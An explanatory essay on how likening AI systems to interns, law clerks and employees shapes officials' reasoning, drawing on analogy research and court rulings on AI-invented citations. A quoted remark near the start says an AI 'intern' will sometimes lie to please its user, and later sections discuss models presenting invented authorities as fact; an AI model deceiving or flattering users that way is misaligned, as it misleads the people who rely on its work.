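# How comparing AI systems with human workers can mislead judges, regulators and procurement officials

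## Why officials compare AI systems with employees

A human-job analogy treats an AI system as if it held a human job, such as intern, clerk, licensed professional or employee. Judges reason this way when they decide how far to rely on a machine-written memo. So do regulators who ask whether medical software should earn something like a licence, and procurement officials who buy an AI "assistant" for each desk. All of them have long practice in deciding what junior staff may do, who reviews their work before it goes out and who answers for their mistakes. AI systems now produce much the same memos, summaries and letters as junior staff.

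Some US judges already use AI in their work. In late 2025 researchers sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and 5.4% used one daily, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Because most of the judges did not reply, and those who use AI may have been more likely to, the true share could be a good deal lower.

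### What a language model does

Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives judges in England and Wales roughly this definition. The developer feeds the program examples instead of writing the rules of prediction by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the program's internal connections, called weights, until the predictions improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into pre-training, which takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad base of information, and post-training, in which the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The developer then combines the model with other software (a chat window,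 filters, web access) and sells the result as a product.

When someone uses the product, the model receives a text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible continuation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this as $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of a continuation $y$ given the prompt $x$ and the weights $\theta$. Software picks one of the likely word-pieces, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. An official can learn most of what matters about how the model works from that expression.

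The weights $\theta$ are the same for everyone who uses a given model. If a court in Leeds and a benefits office in Ohio subscribe to the same version of a product, they send their text to identical copies of one model. Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that the chip clusters running these models often interweave the computations for many chat responses, so each conversation need not have its own machine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that what a user talks to is best understood as a "virtual entity" tied to the memory thread of one conversation, and not as the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware.

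Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so any new information has to enter through the prompt $x$. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* states that "every inference call begins from scratch." A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the product feeds the earlier exchanges back in each time, a technique that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the earliest chatbots. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates what the weights hold from training, what the current prompt contains, and what the product stores outside the model (logs, profiles, documents) and inserts into later prompts. Developers choose whether to include this outside storage, and users can often turn it on or off. In *AI in Chambers* (2025), Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, advises colleagues to use ChatGPT's "Memory" setting only in single-user accounts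 and to disable or reset it in shared ones. The UK Judiciary's warning to judges that public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" concerns what the company keeps and may reuse. The company can store every question even though the model retains nothing from one task to the next.

The maker controls the model's weights. Developers keep adjusting their products after release by training them further and connecting them to new databases. When the model runs on the maker's servers, a new version can reach every customer overnight, perhaps under the same product name. An office that downloads an "open-weight" model and runs it on its own machines avoids this, because the weights stay the same until the office changes them.

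Hallucination is the usual name for false content that a language model presents as fact. In a court, the typical case is an invented judgment with a plausible name and citation. The model produces real and invented citations in the same way, by continuing the text with probable words. Products that first search a legal database help by putting real authorities into the prompt. The word "hallucination" itself compares the model with a human, and critics cited in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) object that it may suggest the machine has experiences and perceives things.

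An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in several steps with software tools. A developer connects a model to tools such as a web browser, a file store and an email account. Some of the model's output then consists of commands, which the surrounding software carries out. The software adds each result to the prompt and runs the model again until the task ends or something stops it. In the older legal sense, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and calling an AI system an agent does not establish whether it has that authority.

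### From infinite interns to the judge's clerk

The intern comparison is older than ChatGPT. The technology analyst Benedict Evans used it in *Ways to think about machine learning* (2018) to explain the technology to large companies, writing that machine learning "gives you infinite interns, or, perhaps, infinite ten year olds". Evans was describing the volume of work it could do. A company could now use software to check every phone call and pick out the angry ones, a job that needs no expertise but had always needed a person. He doubted that the computer would ever match a real intern's judgement.

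The version of the comparison that officials now repeat owes more to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, who turned an image of cheap labour in bulk into advice on supervising one worker. By May 2023 he had published *On-boarding your AI Intern* in the newsletter One Useful Thing. The post told readers that they had each acquired a free intern, fast and somewhat alien, that would "sometimes lie to make you happy". It follows the stages of taking on staff. The reader picks a model, as if hiring, writes it a job description and learns its strengths over five to ten hours of real work. The reader then decides which tasks to keep, which to delegate and review, which to do jointly and which very few to hand over unchecked.

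Mollick's comparison of AI to an intern spread quickly. Business Insider relayed it from CBS News on 20 May 2023, in *A Wharton professor says AI is like an 'intern'* (2023), and within a week the software firm Stride recommended Mollick's post on its blog, in *LLMs are the ultimate interns* (2023). Microsoft later presented the comparison to business customers in *Why one expert says AI is like the world's greatest intern*, where Mollick justified it by saying that generative AI does well at things people do well, such as writing, and less well at things people expect of computers. The comparison thus partly corrected the expectation that AI works like a calculator. Users who expect an intern's work read the draft and send it back instead of giving up at the first invented quotation.

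*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) gives a more general reason to think of a machine as a person. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and aims. Someone who supposes that a bird knows a cat is coming, and is afraid, will correctly expect the bird to fly off, even without knowing any ornithology. This appeals to busy officials because it can seem to let them predict what an AI system will do without studying how it works.

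Judges had a further reason to compare AI systems with employees, because they already supervised law clerks. In the United States a law clerk is a lawyer, often a recent graduate, who researches and drafts for a judge. Schlegel argues in *You Already Know How to Do This* that a judge who has worked with a clerk needs no new method for AI, because reviewing filings, checking citations and refining drafts is the same work as before. Other judges have made similar comparisons. For the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, interviewers spoke in October and November 2025 to 13 judges in 10 states, all early adopters. Several said they treat AI "like a judicial intern" and give it only questions whose general answer they already know, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. These 13 judges are not a representative sample, but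 other judges are likely to copy their habits.

The people who spread the comparison also hedged it. Evans thought it failed where machine learning finds patterns that no person would recognise. Mollick called it a "very loose analogy" in a footnote. Schlegel later concluded in *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment* that the comparison with a seasoned attorney "only goes so far". The judge had asked a legal research tool for a neutral memo on a new case. The tool verified the authorities, worked through the record and produced something that looked like the work of a serious research attorney. The judge's human clerk then correctly pointed out that the case was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained to decide. The tool had followed its instructions, which did not mention mootness.

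### How common the image is

The general public compares AI with many things besides workers. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a sample of Americans, matched to the national population, for the best metaphor for how AI works. They kept 11,790 answers from between May 2023 and August 2024, after removing those that looked machine-written, and used software to help sort them into 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were a tool (such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife) and a brain, with about 10% each, followed by a search engine with 9%. "Assistant", a group that includes employees, came fourth with 8% (941 answers), just ahead of "robot". Teachers, children and friends each made up between 2% and 4%.

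About one American in twelve compared AI to an assistant without being prompted. That share was growing, as were the shares for "teacher" and "friend", while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. Over the whole period, the proportion of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The metaphors also became warmer and slightly less suggestive of competence. These figures don't measure the views of officials, who may well compare AI with staff more readily than other people do because they manage staff. The question was also about how AI works, not how to supervise it.

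Such language may not change people's minds, though its critics assume it does. Hou and colleagues gave US participants several pages of ordinary journalism and company writing about AI. Some read versions edited to describe AI in human-like terms, and others read neutral versions with the same content. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as job losses, safety testing and whether the user, the developer or the system itself bore most responsibility for a harm. Across 815 usable responses, the wording made little or no difference. A separate set of articles about catastrophic risk did shift opinions, so the method could detect a change. But the experiment tested only vocabulary, in a single sitting, and an official who reasons about an AI system by comparing it with an employee does more than choose words. According to structure mapping, the leading psychological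 theory of analogy, the official carries relations over from one case to the other, such as the relation between a supervisor and the person supervised.

### What an official needs to know

Before relying on an AI system, or letting others rely on it, an official wants to know how it will fail, how to check it, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Comparing the system with an employee gives the official a quick answer to each question.

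An official who compares an AI system with an employee expects it to make the mistakes of a new recruit. The official expects more errors on hard and unfamiliar tasks than on easy ones, and so assumes that a system able to write a competent memo on a difficult point of law can copy a case number correctly. The official also expects the system to hesitate or ask when it is out of its depth, and to do better next time once corrected. Mollick gives similar advice, which is to treat an error as you would a person's by pointing it out, asking for better and seeing whether the work improves. The comparison can also lead officials to explain hallucination as a wish to please, since that is presumably why an intern would invent a source.

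Officials then check an AI system much as they would supervise a new employee. They start by limiting the tasks it may do. Thomson Reuters' *The judge's guide to AI adoption without compromising authority* gives judges the rule "If a clerk can't do it, AI can't do it", and Judge Bowon Kwon of Korea's IP High Court, quoted by Thomson Reuters, proposes a similar test: "Would I delegate this task to another person?" Officials then review the work as closely as the worker's seniority requires. Schlegel tells judges to treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Another judge, writing in Law360's *Judges On AI*, forms a preliminary view before opening a clerk's memo and verifies afterwards, and uses AI output at the same point in the process. With people, though, close review is temporary. After six months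 of clean work, a supervisor starts to read samples, concentrates on the difficult files and relies on a colleague's second look to catch the rest. An official who supervises AI in the same way will expect to check it less closely as it builds up a record.

Of the three, responsibility looks the easiest, because whoever assigns the work and signs it answers for it. In its *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), the City and County of San Francisco tells staff that "you are ultimately responsible for any content you use or share", whether AI or a human generated it. In England, the High Court's 2025 judgment in Ayinde likened a lawyer's duty to check AI research to the duty to check a trainee's. Under vicarious liability, an employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and an official may assume that a public body or a company is liable for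 its AI system in the same way. Some judges also apply the comparison to disclosure. Schlegel told Everlaw, a legal software company, that courts that demand to know whether a lawyer used AI never ask the same about staff: "we don't ask if you used a law clerk."

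## How analogies lead people to unchecked conclusions

Structure mapping is the theory that people understand an analogy by matching relations in something familiar, the source, to relations in something less familiar, the target. The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed it in the early 1980s. Other accounts have appeared since, but Gentner writes in *Analogy* (2025) that researchers now generally agree that people match the two sides in roughly this way.

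The stock example compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system. As Gentner and Gentner (1983) point out in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, nobody who hears this comparison should expect the nucleus to be yellow and hot like the sun. "Yellow" and "hot" are attributes, which describe one thing on its own, and people mostly leave them behind. They carry over relations, which connect two or more things: the planet revolves around the sun, so the electron revolves around the nucleus. If the analogy pairs each source object $b_i$ with a target object $t_i$, the hearer takes a relation $R$ that holds in the source and assumes that it holds in the target too:

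$$R(b_i, b_j) \rightarrow R(t_i, t_j)$$

When people draw an analogy, they prefer to carry over relations that belong to a larger system, especially a system of causes, a preference Gentner and Gentner call systematicity. The sun is hotter and more massive than its planets, but only the difference in mass helps explain which body circles which, so people carry over "more massive than" and drop "hotter than".

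The reference article *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* describes the process in three steps. First, the person aligns the two situations by matching their corresponding parts. Second, the person projects inferences, filling gaps in the target with material from the source. Minervino and Oberholzer (2007), in *Falsa memoria de inferencias analógicas*, describe projection as copying a statement about the source and swapping in the names from the target. The result is a candidate inference, which is true of the source but still needs checking in the target. Third, the person checks the inference. According to Gentner, it must fit the mapping consistently and must not contradict what the person already knows about the target. If the person has a goal, the inference should also be relevant to that goal.

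Someone can compare an AI system to a human worker, and draw conclusions about the system from what they know about the worker, while knowing very little about the system itself. Checking those conclusions takes more knowledge, because a person who knows nothing about the system knows no facts that would contradict a false one.

### The AI system as a junior clerk

Suppose a colleague tells a judge that a new legal research tool is "basically a junior clerk". The judge matches the tool to the clerk, the prompt to the clerk's instructions, and the tool's answer to the clerk's memo. Several relations hold in both cases. The judge sets the task, the memo or answer responds to it and may contain mistakes, and the judge is responsible for the ruling that relies on it. The judge leaves the clerk's age and law school out of the comparison because they are attributes of the clerk, not relations.

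In chambers, though, these relations belong to a system of causes. Clerks improve because judges correct them. They check their citations partly because a careless clerk may lose the job or the reference, and they admit when they are lost because a bluff is likely to come out later. When the judge copies these statements and substitutes "the tool" for "the clerk", the result is a set of candidate inferences:

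| True of a junior clerk | Candidate inference about the tool | What the judge would find on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from correction | It will stop making a mistake once the judge points it out | Partly true within one conversation, but a new conversation starts without the correction unless the product has stored it |
| Fears dismissal, and so takes care | It has a reason to check its own work | The tool has no job to lose. Its maker can lose a customer, which is a reason to improve the product but puts no extra care into today's memo |
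| Admits not knowing | A confident answer has something behind it | A model can produce an invented citation in the same way as a real one. How often a product declines to answer varies, and the judge would have to test it |

A clerk's confident memo deserves some trust partly because the clerk fears dismissal. Few judges would claim that a research tool has this fear, but a judge can extend the same trust to the tool without noticing what supported it. Systematicity makes this more likely, because people most readily transfer the parts of a clerk's working life that are closely linked as causes and effects. It explains which inferences people draw, but not whether those inferences are true.

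Gentner reports that a difference tends to "pop out" when it fills the same role on both sides of a comparison. People comparing a clerk with an AI tool can easily see that the clerk draws a salary while the tool has a subscription fee, and that the clerk takes a day to do what the tool does in a minute. By the same logic, they may overlook facts about the tool that have no counterpart in a clerk's life. For example, the tool can work in a thousand other courts at the same moment, and its supplier can replace it overnight with a slightly different version under the same name.

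Surface resemblance also helps explain why a judge reading a machine-written memo thinks of a clerk. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who gave people scenarios analogous to popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to argue by analogy. 70% used the film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the two shared only underlying relations. A machine-written memo has the headings, tone and citations of a clerk's memo, so it would bring a clerk to mind however differently the two were written. Relying on surface resemblance usually does little harm, because in ordinary life things that look alike often work alike.

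Structure mapping also helps to sort good objections from bad ones. In a 1982 version of their paper, Gentner and Gentner note that it would miss the point to object that the nucleus isn't yellow like the sun. A physicist who objects that a revolving electron would give off light, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus has found a real problem, because the objection challenges a relation. Likewise, when a judge compares an AI system with a clerk, "It will not remember your correction next week" is a much better reply than the weak objection that "The AI isn't a person."

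### Electricity as water or as a crowd

This assumes that people reason with their analogies. They might only borrow the vocabulary, as someone can speak of electric "current" without thinking of a river. Hou and colleagues' finding that human-like wording barely changed opinions about AI is consistent with that possibility. Gentner and Gentner tested whether people reason with analogies by using problems that nobody could solve just by repeating an analogy's words.

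Students had to say whether the current in each of four small circuits would be greater than, equal to or less than the current in a circuit with one battery and one resistor (a part that impedes the current). Each of the four contained either two batteries or two resistors, connected in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). Two batteries in series increase the current, while two in parallel leave it the same. Two resistors in series reduce the current and two in parallel increase it, although beginners tend to think that more resistors always mean less current.

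A student who pictures electricity as flowing water should do well on questions about combining batteries. A battery is like a raised tank, and the pressure depends on the height of the water. Stacking one tank on another doubles the height and so the pressure, but putting a second tank alongside the first adds no height. The water analogy helps less with resistors. They become narrow stretches of pipe, and two narrow stretches seem like twice the obstacle whether they are placed end to end or side by side. A student who pictures a moving crowd should find resistors easier and batteries harder. Resistors become gates, and two gates side by side let more people through than one, but nothing in a crowd behaves much like a battery.

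In their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner gave the problems to 36 high-school and college students who knew little physics, then asked which picture they had used. They analysed only the 15 who had used one picture throughout: seven who pictured a flowing fluid and understood how water behaves, and eight who pictured moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. The statistical evidence is weak, however. They report the result as significant at the usual .05 level, but their figures (F = 4.53, with 1 and 13 degrees of freedom) give a probability of about .053, slightly above that cutoff. The students also chose their own pictures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

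The second experiment taught each participant an analogy, so that participants didn't choose their own. Eighteen students with little or no knowledge of electronics read a one-page explanation of electricity as water driven by a pump, water from a reservoir, or a crowd of mice urged along a corridor by a loudspeaker. On parallel resistors, 93% of the mouse group's answers put the current at or above its level with one resistor, compared with 63% in the two water groups combined. That measure is generous because it counts "the same" as well as "above", which is the right answer. On a stricter test, the mouse group got 71% correct, compared with 50% and 40% in the two water groups, but with so few students the gap could easily be chance.

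The prediction about batteries failed. Students who had learned the reservoir analogy did no better than the others on parallel batteries, and on one of the two tests the mouse group beat them. Gentner and Gentner found a likely reason when they asked the students about water. Most did not know that two reservoirs side by side give no more pressure than one, so they had no correct relation to carry over to batteries. Similarly, an official who wrongly believes that confident employees are usually right can carry that mistake over to an AI system when comparing it with staff.

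In one of Gentner and Gentner's interviews, a subject who was thinking of water concluded that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the interviewer suggested thinking of a crowd instead, the subject quickly saw that two gates would let twice as many people through. The circuit was the same both times, and the subject had received no new information about electricity.

### Remembering what nobody wrote

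People can also lose track of where a conclusion came from. *Representational Change and Analogy* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 2002) reports four experiments in which participants read about one subject and then about a possible parallel. In one version, the subject was the legalisation of marijuana and the parallel was Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol. The text about Prohibition mentioned that people went on drinking and bought their alcohol on the black market. Participants were later shown a list of sentences and asked which ones they had read. The list included new sentences, some of which applied facts about Prohibition to marijuana, for instance that people still smoke it but have to buy it on the black market.

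People who read an analogy can later mistake inferences they drew from it for statements in the text. On average, participants accepted 54% of these inferences as sentences they had read, according to Bharj and Hegarty (2015), in *A Postcolonial Feminist Critique of Harem Analogies in Psychological Science*. Blanchette and Dunbar found the effect after different delays, with an unfamiliar subject, and when the two situations had little in common on the surface. Reading times suggested that people drew the inferences while reading about the parallel case, before the test.

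*Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 1999) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers. Undergraduates read a text on marijuana or on public money for sports stadiums, and the 44 who returned a week later were asked to write down what they remembered as precisely as they could. Of those whose text had ended with an analogy, 57% included at least one inference from it, against 24% of those who had read no analogy. Some of the inferences were common knowledge, which is why people who had read no analogy also included them. The difference came mostly from people who had read a long text of about three pages, where the figures were 75% and 25%. Only two of the 12 people who read a long text with an analogy mentioned the analogy itself. Among those who read a one-paragraph text with an analogy, seven of 11 mentioned it, but the analogy made no significant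 difference to how many people recalled an inference. These groups are tiny, but the long-text result is relevant here because officials usually meet comparisons in long documents. Someone who reads a thirty-page briefing on AI procurement may remember the claim that the system improves with feedback but forget that it came from a comparison with interns.

Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen (2005) tested whether people can resist an inference they dislike. According to Bharj and Hegarty, participants read about the position of gay people in society, and some also read a comparison with the past persecution of left-handed people. Those who read the comparison wrongly remembered reading an average of 37% of the inferences it suggested, regardless of their feelings about gay people or how sound they thought the comparison was. The test sentences resembled sentences about left-handers that only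 this group had seen, so familiarity alone might have explained the errors. The researchers therefore added sentences with almost the same wording but the opposite meaning. People who had read the comparison were no more likely than the others to "recognise" those.

Bharj and Hegarty ran their own version with 249 people, most of them probably in Britain. Everyone read a text about animal mating that called the animals' social units "groups", called them "harems", or called them "harems" and added a paragraph about harems in Middle Eastern Muslim societies. Readers of the added paragraph falsely recognised 28.8% of the inferences about animals, compared with 13% for readers who saw only the word "harem" and 15% for those who saw "group". Bharj and Hegarty concede that their test, unlike the one with reversed sentences, doesn't rule out familiarity as the cause. But the loaded word alone had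 no measurable effect on memory, which agrees with what Hou and colleagues found about human-like words for AI. Calling a product an "assistant" may therefore matter less than a paragraph of guidance on managing it like one.

The experiment that best distinguishes believing a sentence from remembering it concerns legal responsibility. Minervino and Oberholzer had psychology students in Buenos Aires read about Bruno, who was driving slowly through a green light when someone accidentally pushed a woman into the road and his car hit her. Some students then read about a man who mistook a youth for an armed attacker, fired towards the pavement to scare him, and wounded him. That text stated that the gunman was responsible and owed the youth compensation. A reader who follows the analogy would treat the car as a dangerous object like the gun, and Bruno as liable. The control group read the same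 statements about responsibility in a story that was not analogous, so the wording was equally familiar to both groups.

Among the 117 students analysed, those who had read the analogous story wrongly recognised 43% of the inferences about Bruno as statements from the text, compared with 11% in the control group. But they were about as inclined as the control group to agree that Bruno was liable, averaging 2.86 on a five-point scale against 2.79. Students who misremembered an inference also agreed with it no more than students who didn't. Minervino and Oberholzer concluded that false recognition is a mistake about what the text said, not evidence that anyone has changed their mind about the accident.

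Minervino and Oberholzer then repeated the experiment with a third group, who had to write out each inference by substituting Bruno, his car and the woman into the statements about the gunman. This almost abolished the false memories. Students who wrote out the inferences falsely recognised 16% of them, compared with 14% in the control group and 51% among students who read the analogy in the ordinary way. (The analysis left out 16 students who wrote the inferences incorrectly, which may have made the effect look slightly stronger.) Writing the inferences out did not make students more sceptical, however. This time both groups that read the analogy agreed with the inferences more than the control group did, and the students who wrote them out agreed at least as much as those who didn't. Agreement was 3.05 among those who wrote them out, 2.91 among those who only read the analogy and 2.64 in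 the control group. An official who lists what a comparison implies will probably remember where each item came from, but still has to check which items are true.

Minervino and Oberholzer also suggest, but did not test, that a false memory might affect the beliefs of people who know nothing about a subject. Such people may accept a claim only because an authority seems to have made it, so they would be more likely to believe an inference wrongly credited to that authority. The students in the study had their own ideas about car accidents and could judge Bruno's case for themselves. If Minervino and Oberholzer are right, the officials most at risk are those who know least about how AI systems work and most trust the guidance they read.

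### Crime as a beast or a virus

The experiments most often cited to show that a comparison can change policy preferences are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), participants read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city, but both groups saw the same crime statistics. Asked what Addison should do, readers of the beast version leaned more towards police and prisons, and readers of the virus version more towards social reform. In one experiment, where the two versions differed by a single word, 71% of the beast group and 54% of the virus group proposed tougher enforcement. Most participants said the statistics had influenced their answer, and few thought the metaphor had. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the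 report, which suggests that an earlier metaphor works by shaping how people read the facts that follow it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* they argued that the original design left room for other explanations. For example, it had no version without a metaphor, so it could not show whether the beast metaphor increased support for enforcement or the virus metaphor reduced it. They ran four experiments that included a neutral version, and in two of them they also recorded people's preferences before the reading. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more whichever version they read, and the metaphor made no difference.

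In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, so researchers needed to update the policy options they offered. They found the effect again in two new studies. Overall, the evidence suggests that a one-word metaphor sometimes has a modest effect on opinion, depending on the details of the test. This is weak support for the claim that calling an AI system an "intern" changes a regulator's decisions. The electricity experiments are more relevant to officials, because an official who reasons from an employee to an AI system works through a chain of relations rather than just reacting to a word.

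### Whether legal training protects judges

None of these experiments was designed to test officials; the participants were students or members of the public. Judges might do better because they regularly compare cases, hear opposing lawyers attack the comparisons, and usually have to give written reasons that a higher court may read.

In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman (2017) argue on psychological grounds that lawyers see analogies differently from laypeople. What people see as similar depends on what they know, so a lawyer may notice at once that two cases are legally alike when a layperson sees only that both involve a boat. Gentner reports that as people gain expertise in a field, they get better at recalling cases with the same underlying relations. If expertise has this effect on judges, experiments on laypeople probably overstate how easily surface resemblance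 misleads judges comparing one precedent with another.

That protection may not extend to comparisons between a clerk and a language model. The expertise that Gentner describes is specific to a field, and a judge's field is law. In structure mapping, people draw inferences from what they know about the source and use what they know about the target to reject the bad ones. A judge who has supervised thirty clerks but never studied a language model can draw many inferences about the model and check few of them. Judges' habit of demanding reasons should help once somebody challenges the comparison in argument. It helps less when a judge makes the comparison alone in chambers while deciding how closely to read a memo.

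Legal scholars also disagree about how much analogies contribute to legal reasoning. In 1896 New York's highest court had to decide whether a steamboat company was liable for money stolen from a passenger's cabin. An innkeeper would have been liable without proof of carelessness, but a railway would not have been for a theft from a sleeping berth. The court compared the steamboat to an inn and ruled for the passenger. Sceptics argue that such a comparison doesn't decide a case, because a steamboat resembles both an inn and a train. In their view, whatever rule or policy the court used to choose between those resemblances decided the case.

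Sunstein (1993) defends analogy in *On Analogical Reasoning*. He accepts that judges need some principle for deciding which similarities are relevant, but says it can be modest. Judges who disagree about the deep purposes of liability can still agree that the cabin is like the hotel room. Similarly, a panel of judges could agree that someone must check an AI system's draft, as someone must check a clerk's, without settling what an AI system is. Sunstein also warns that analogical reasoning goes wrong when people give too little attention to the relevant differences or to the principle behind the comparison.

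In *Exemplary Reasoning*, Brewer (1996) describes a more demanding process, in which a judge who is unsure about a case uses the analogy to arrive at a possible rule, then tests that rule against the reasons that would justify it and against other cases before applying it. For the steamboat, the rule might be that a business that rents private rooms to travellers must compensate them for any theft, because guests have to leave their property within reach of the staff. The railway berth is a test case, and the rule passes if an open berth differs from a locked cabin in a way that matters to that reason.

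Brewer's method is a legal version of the evaluation step in structure mapping, and it separates conclusions that the clerk comparison treats as one. The rule that a judge must check any draft that goes out under the judge's name clearly applies to AI drafts, because the parties are entitled to the judge's own decision whoever or whatever wrote the draft. The rule that a judge may check less closely after six months of good work assumes that the same person, with the same habits and the same reasons to be careful, will write the next memo. To apply that rule to an AI system, a judge has to find out whether the product is still running the same model and whether good work on past tasks predicts good work on the next one.

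## The duty to supervise AI like a junior colleague

The leading English judgment on lawyers' use of AI likens relying on it to relying on a trainee. In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson, sitting in the High Court, dealt with lawyers in two cases who had put invented authorities before the courts. One case was a homeless man's claim against a London council over temporary housing, in which a pupil barrister (a barrister in supervised training) had drafted and signed a document relying on five judgments that did not exist. The other was an £89.4 million claim against a bank, in which a solicitor used legal research his client had done with AI tools without checking it. *Responsible Legal Augmentation* (Abbasi, 2025) reports that the client's witness statement cited 45 authorities, 18 of them invented.

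The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* reports that the judges called this duty no different from a lawyer's responsibility when using the work of a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister, or information from an internet search.

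The judges compared AI with an internet search as well as a trainee, which limits what the trainee comparison can prove. In the terms of structure mapping, they carried over one relation, that a lawyer who puts research before a court must first make sure it is right. That relation holds for both the trainee and the search engine, even though only the trainee has a career to protect. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on AI resembling a person, and a judge could have reached it from the search engine alone.

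The two comparisons suggest different ways of checking. A solicitor who supervises a trainee asks how the trainee found a case, looks harder at the difficult points and checks less as the trainee improves. Someone who finds a case through a search engine opens the judgment and reads it. Sharp and Johnson chose the search-engine method and listed places to look, including the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments and the official Law Reports.

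The High Court also rejected advice that would make good sense for a trainee. In an earlier tax case, a tribunal had suggested ways of reducing the risk of false citations, such as telling the AI tool not to answer if it was unsure and asking it about the weaknesses of the argument. Abbasi quotes the High Court's reply that these requests do not materially reduce the risk and that the essential safeguard is still to check the output against an authoritative source.

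Trainees and pupils, unlike chatbots, also have professional duties of their own, so when their work goes wrong both they and their supervisors may have to answer for it. When a lawyer takes an invented case directly from a chatbot, no junior shares the blame. The pupil barrister denied using AI, but the court found that she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and then given untruthful evidence about it. Either would be enough to start contempt proceedings, but the court decided not to, partly because she was so junior and was working beyond her competence. Instead it referred her to her regulator again and asked the regulator to look into whether her supervisors had given her suitable work, according to 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers that represented the law centre in the case.

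### Model Rule 5.3 and the word "person"

American lawyers reach a similar position through a written rule. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only once their state adopts its own version. Model Rule 5.3 covers help from people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and investigators. A firm's managers, and any lawyer who directly supervises such a person, must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations. The lawyer is responsible for the person's misconduct only in certain circumstances, such as when the lawyer ordered or knowingly approved it.

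The ABA's ethics committee applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists supervision among the opinion's major themes. The committee applied the rule mainly to the people who use or supply the tools. It said that managers should set clear policies on AI, and that supervisors should make sure the firm's lawyers and other staff receive training and meet their obligations when they use it. For tools bought from an outside company, the committee drew on its older advice about outsourcing and cloud storage that lawyers should look into a supplier's reliability, security and handling of confidential information.

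Some commentators go further and treat the software itself as the assistant. The Tech-Savvy Lawyer's *Lessons from ABA's Formal Opinion 512* summarises Rule 5.3 as covering "nonlawyer assistants, including AI tools". The rule's history gives this reading some support, although its text still refers to a "person". In 2012 the ABA changed the last word of the rule's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance" and added a comment about outside services, including internet storage of client files.

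In January 2024, six months before the ABA's opinion, the Florida Bar acknowledged in Ethics Opinion 24-1 that Florida's rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but advised that many of the same standards are still a useful guide for using AI. It told lawyers to review AI work in situations where they would have to review a paralegal's. The Bar openly presented this comparison with a human job as an analogy.

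California's State Bar relies more on the lawyer's own duties of competence and diligence. Under its guidance, lawyers must review AI output for accuracy before it goes to a court and cannot delegate their professional judgement to AI. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, does not rely on the comparison. In December 2025 its rules committee noted that a lawyer may write a filing alone, delegate part of it to a subordinate or use generative AI, and that the court's rules do not directly regulate this choice. In each case, whoever signs the filing attests that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its accuracy.

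Taken literally, the comparison with a nonlawyer assistant could weaken a lawyer's duty. Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts to supervise, so a lawyer who had written a sensible AI policy and trained the staff might argue that this was enough, even if an invented case reached the court. Judges have not accepted that argument, because they start from the signature on the filing, not the quality of the supervision.

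### Lawyers who left the reading to someone else

Courts have had many opportunities to apply these rules. One researcher counted over 1,000 hallucination cases worldwide by April 2026, according to Above the Law's *It’s Not An AI Hallucination*, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 on US federal dockets in the first three months of 2026. If that pace continued, the federal courts alone would have added about 600 more by early December. An error rate cannot be calculated from these totals, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had none.

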